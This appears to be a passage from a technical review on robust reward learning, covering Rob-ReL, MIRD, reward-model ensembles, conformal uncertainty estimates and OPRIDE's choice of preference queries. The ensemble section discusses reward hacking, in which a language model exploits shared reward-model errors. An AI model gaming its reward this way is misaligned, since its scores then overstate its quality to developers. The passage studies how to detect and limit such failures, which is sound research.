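No single algorithm finds the robust choice for every application. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It accepts error-free comparisons of trajectories, error-free comparisons of whole policies, and demonstrations by someone who falls short of optimal by at most a stated amount. It searches the feasible set for the rewards that give the smallest and largest difference between the two policies, then returns the midpoint of those two values and half the gap between them. Both searches are convex problems, which Rob-ReL solves by alternately adjusting the reward and the penalties for breaking constraints.

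With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate's error is at most $I+\epsilon$, and the reported uninformativeness is within $\epsilon$ of its true value. The number of samples and computing steps required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. However, the samples are used to estimate the policies and environments, and the guarantee assumes that the preference labels are correct.

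Rob-ReL's guarantee also requires that some reward satisfy every constraint with room to spare. Two opposite labels on the same pair rule this out, because only equal totals satisfy both, so the guarantee doesn't apply if a person contradicts themselves even once. Allowing a small shortfall on each comparison would restore the condition, since equal totals would then satisfy every constraint with room to spare, but the researcher would have to choose the size of the shortfall.

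Lazzati and Metelli tested Rob-ReL on a simulated three-lane road, along which an agent passes balls, squares and triangles. A hypothetical person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Under her values, always steering right is better than always steering left by 0.39. From six pieces of feedback consistent with those values, Rob-ReL computed a range of −0.62 to 1.02 for this difference and returned 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. The actual error was 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred. The test used the exact policies and environment, so it illustrates the robust choice but doesn't show how well the method works with limited samples.

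### Wide enough to be safe, narrow enough to act

The robust choice assumes that the true reward is in the set. A researcher who doubts this can widen the set, but may then learn too little to act. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies this trade-off for two conflicting learned rewards. In its example, a person says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. At least one of the methods used to learn the two rewards must have made a wrong assumption. The usual Bayesian approach of multiplying the two likelihoods then gives every reward a very low probability, and rescaling the result is likely to produce nonsense.

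They look instead for a broad distribution over rewards that an agent can use while it learns more. They set out four desiderata for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

- The distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other, in case errors affect individual weights.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs. If one source wants the shortest flight and the other the cheapest, an assistant should also consider the flights in between.
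- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
- Behaviour that suits each source should be about equally common.

The first two favour a wide distribution and the third a narrow one. Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines the behaviour that the two input rewards produce instead of averaging their weights. It simulates agents that follow each reward, mixes their trajectories in a random proportion, and finds a reward that would produce the mixture. Repeating this gives a distribution of rewards that produce behaviour between that of the two inputs. Acting on any of them earns, on average, at least as much true reward as acting on the worse of the two inputs. This is useful if one source is roughly right, but it offers little protection if both are badly wrong.

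MIRD satisfies the third and fourth desiderata but not the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents whose weights come partly from each source. It satisfies the first, second and fourth desiderata, but only a weak form of the third that applies when every such combination of weights leads to the same behaviour.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested these methods in a simulated kitchen, where the agent is penalized for actions that destroy its ability to satisfy other rewards in the distribution. Flour can become pasta, or it can become dough and then either cake or toast. One source gave cake 3 points and the other gave toast 3, while both gave pasta 1. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which suits both sources. With MIRD-IF, it kept the flour, because the weights for cake and toast might both be zero, which would make pasta the best meal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count dough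 as correct when testing informativeness and as a failure when testing robustness to errors in single weights, but the two input rewards don't determine which standard applies.

A distribution can also be too wide to guide even an easy decision. When both sources favoured making another cake, with weights of about 0.1 and 1, every method succeeded except one that centred a bell curve on the average of the two weights. That curve gives about a 22% chance that the person dislikes cake. The kitchen was a small test with known rules, so these results illustrate the trade-off but don't show how well MIRD would work with a language model.

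### Reward models that agree until they matter

For a neural network, nobody can list all the rewards that fit the labels, so developers often train a handful of reward models, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models which agree on outputs like their training data often disagree on the outputs of a language model trained to score highly. The labels constrained the reward models much less on these new outputs.

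Averaging the ensemble's scores can help because the members' worst mistakes often differ. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports that single reward networks gave wrongly high scores to situations outside the data, and that new agents trained on the finished reward sought out those situations. A five-member ensemble eliminated these failures in a small simulated environment. If one member wrongly gives an output 10 points and the other four give it 0, the average is only 2. But if all five make the same mistake, the average is still 10, and their agreement makes the score look reliable.

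*Helping or Herding?* found that reward hacking, in which the language model exploits the reward model's errors, survives when all members share similar errors. More recently, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analysed this by separating the errors that judges share from those on which they differ. Averaging removes only the latter. Suppose each of $K$ members has an error with variance $v$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error and the expected variance between members are

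$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad v(1-\rho).$$

With five members and a correlation of 0.9, the average has a typical error of $0.96\sqrt v$, but the members typically differ by only $0.32\sqrt v$. Their spread therefore understates the error by a factor of three. Adding members hardly helps, because averaging does not remove the error they share.

A developer who picks the highest-scoring output can choose badly even when the average error is small, because errors in an output's favour help it to win. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* therefore bounds how far the winner's score overstates its quality and how much worse the winner is than the best candidate, assuming that very large errors are rare. The correlations between pairs of judges also don't determine how often all the judges err together. If three judges each err half the time and every pair is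 independent, all three might err together in a quarter of cases or in none.

The range of an ensemble's scores can be much narrower than a valid confidence set, because members trained on the same labels share the chance errors in those labels. If five members were independent and each equally likely to score an output too high or too low, their range would contain the true score about 94% of the time. But five Bradley-Terry models trained from different random starts on the thirty answers about A, B and C would all reach scores of 0.13, 0 and −0.13. The ensemble would have no spread, even though the 95% interval for the gap between A and B is 0.13 ± 1.02. Training each member on a random resample of the labels would make the spread reflect these chance errors, but not a bias shared by most annotators.

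A single model can also estimate its own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict a range of possible ratings for each answer, then calibrate the range with conformal prediction. They measured each method's accuracy on the half of the test answers for which its estimated uncertainty was lowest. On the HelpSteer dataset, their model explained 54% of the variation in ratings, compared with 40% for an ensemble. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 79% and 63%. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the half was selected separately for each method.

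These intervals cover ratings, not the true reward, and the coverage holds only if new answers resemble the held-out ones. As a language model is trained on the reward, its answers become less like the held-out ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave broader tests of language-model training to future work, so their experiments don't support the abstract's claim that the method reduces reward hacking.

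### Shrinking a set with evidence

More labels are most useful for shrinking a set when they answer a question to which the rewards in the set imply different answers. Lazzati and Metelli define a question's information gain as how much its answer reduces uninformativeness, and suggest asking the question with the largest guaranteed gain. In the gamble with a win worth 9 to 11, asking people to compare the win with the safe outcome gains nothing, since every reward in the set already implies the same answer. Asking whether they would take the gamble reduces the worst loss from 0.5 to zero if they answer without error.

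When answers are noisy, no single label can rule out a reward with certainty, and finding out which of two similar outputs is better can take more comparisons than the answer is worth. In the three-output example, if the true gap between two outputs is 0.13, it would take nearly 600 comparisons per pair to shrink the 95% interval until it excludes zero. Choosing the worse of those two outputs would lose only 0.13 points each time.

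Repeated labels can also shrink a set by replacing the assumed flip rate, on which the violation budget depends heavily, with an estimate. The estimate is only modestly precise. If people give the same answer to 68% of 200 repeated questions, the estimated flip rate is 20%, with a rough 95% upper limit of 25%. Repeating 200 questions is a small effort for a dataset of 100,000 labels, but it would be absurd for one of thirty. The chance of error in the estimated flip rate adds to the chance of error in the budget, so two steps that are each 95% reliable are only guaranteed to be 90% reliable together. If the measured rate is higher than the assumed one, the set has to grow.

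A third approach chooses questions by their effect on behaviour. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, observe that rewards can disagree greatly about situations that no good policy would enter. Labels that resolve those disagreements improve the reward model without improving the agent. Their theoretical method keeps a confidence set of rewards and a list of policies that might be optimal under some member. It then selects two of these policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, to make

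$$[V_{r_1}(\pi_1)-V_{r_2}(\pi_1)] - [V_{r_1}(\pi_2)-V_{r_2}(\pi_2)]$$

as large as possible, where $V_r(\pi)$ is a cautious estimate of the policy's total reward under $r$. One surviving reward then strongly prefers the first policy, while another strongly prefers the second, and a person compares a trajectory from each. The expression is the diameter again, restricted to policies that are still in contention.

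The practical version, OPRIDE, trains several reward models on resampled labels and estimates future reward under each. It then searches stored robot trajectories for the two on which these estimates disagree most. Yang and colleagues tested this way of choosing questions against others, keeping the rest of the method the same. Over seven simulated robot-arm tasks, the average score was 83 for OPRIDE, 58 for random questions and 57 for questions on which the reward models themselves disagreed.

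Much of that advantage came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, where OPRIDE scored 79 on each and the alternatives scored below 30. On the other five tasks, OPRIDE averaged 85 and the alternatives averaged 73 and 74. In another comparison, on ten robot-arm tasks with ten questions per task, OPRIDE's individual task results average 67 (the paper states 65), while the best competing method averaged 57. On six maze tasks, OPRIDE's lead was smaller, at 57 to 53.

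Ten questions are very few if the answers are unreliable. If a fifth of labels are flipped, about two of the ten answers will be wrong, and later questions will depend on them. Human labelling would probably need repeated answers to each chosen question, which reduces the savings.

### Shrinking a set by assumption

A researcher can also shrink a set without collecting more data, by lowering the assumed limit on corrupt labels. In the example where A won 74 of 100 comparisons, lowering the limit from 10 to 5 narrows the interval from 0.58–1.66 to 0.80–1.32. The worst error in estimating the gap falls from 0.54 to 0.26, but the researcher has learned nothing more about people's preferences.

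According to Lazzati and Metelli, a stricter assumption lowers the uninformativeness, which they can calculate, but may increase the error from misspecification, which they can't. They accept this trade-off if the assumption seems realistic, and otherwise conclude that the data are insufficient for the application. The same trade-off applies to assuming logistic noise, a linear reward or a limit on the range of scores. One can at least check whether the decision depends on the assumption. A leads B under either limit on corruption, so a developer choosing between A and B doesn't need to decide which limit is right. The exact gap between A and B does depend on the limit, and reporting only the narrower interval would hide that.

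### The worst case or the average

Choosing by the worst case requires no probabilities for the rewards in the set, but it gives an implausible reward as much influence as a likely one. Suppose 999 candidate rewards score a new answer one point above the current one, and one scores it two points below. Keeping the current answer risks losing 1 point and switching risks losing 2, so the worst-case choice is to keep it. If the class of rewards is very flexible, an answer unlike anything in the data could have any score, so every choice has an unlimited worst loss and the rule gives no guidance. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by assuming that the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1.

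Averaging over the 1,000 rewards in the first example would favour the switch, as long as all of them are about equally likely. The labels alone don't determine how likely each reward is, so a Bayesian also needs a prior. Treating all possibilities as equally likely is still a choice of prior, because the result depends on how one describes the possibilities.

Suppose a new answer's lead over the current one could be anywhere from −1 to 3 points, and switching is worthwhile only if the average lead exceeds 0.75. If every lead in this range is equally likely, the average is 1, so switching is worthwhile. A lead of −1 means that people choose the new answer 27% of the time, and a lead of 3 means they choose it 95% of the time. If every choice probability between these is equally likely, the average lead is 0.57, which is too small to justify switching.

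| Rule | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst loss | Switching could lose 1.75, staying could lose 2.25 | Switch |
| Best worst case relative to the current answer | Switching could lose 1.75, staying changes nothing | Stay |
| Average, with all gaps equally likely | A lead of 1 exceeds the cost of 0.75 | Switch |
| Average, with all choice probabilities equally likely | A lead of 0.57 does not | Stay |

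The two worst-case rules lead to different choices because they define failure differently. One counts a missed improvement as a loss, while the other, which resembles the pessimistic rule of Zhan and colleagues, counts only doing worse than the current answer. The second suits a developer whose present system is safe and whose mistakes would be hard to reverse. Averaging is better suited to many small, reversible decisions, if plausible priors lead to similar choices. Here the priors lead to different choices, so collecting more labels on these two answers is better if it costs less than a wrong decision.
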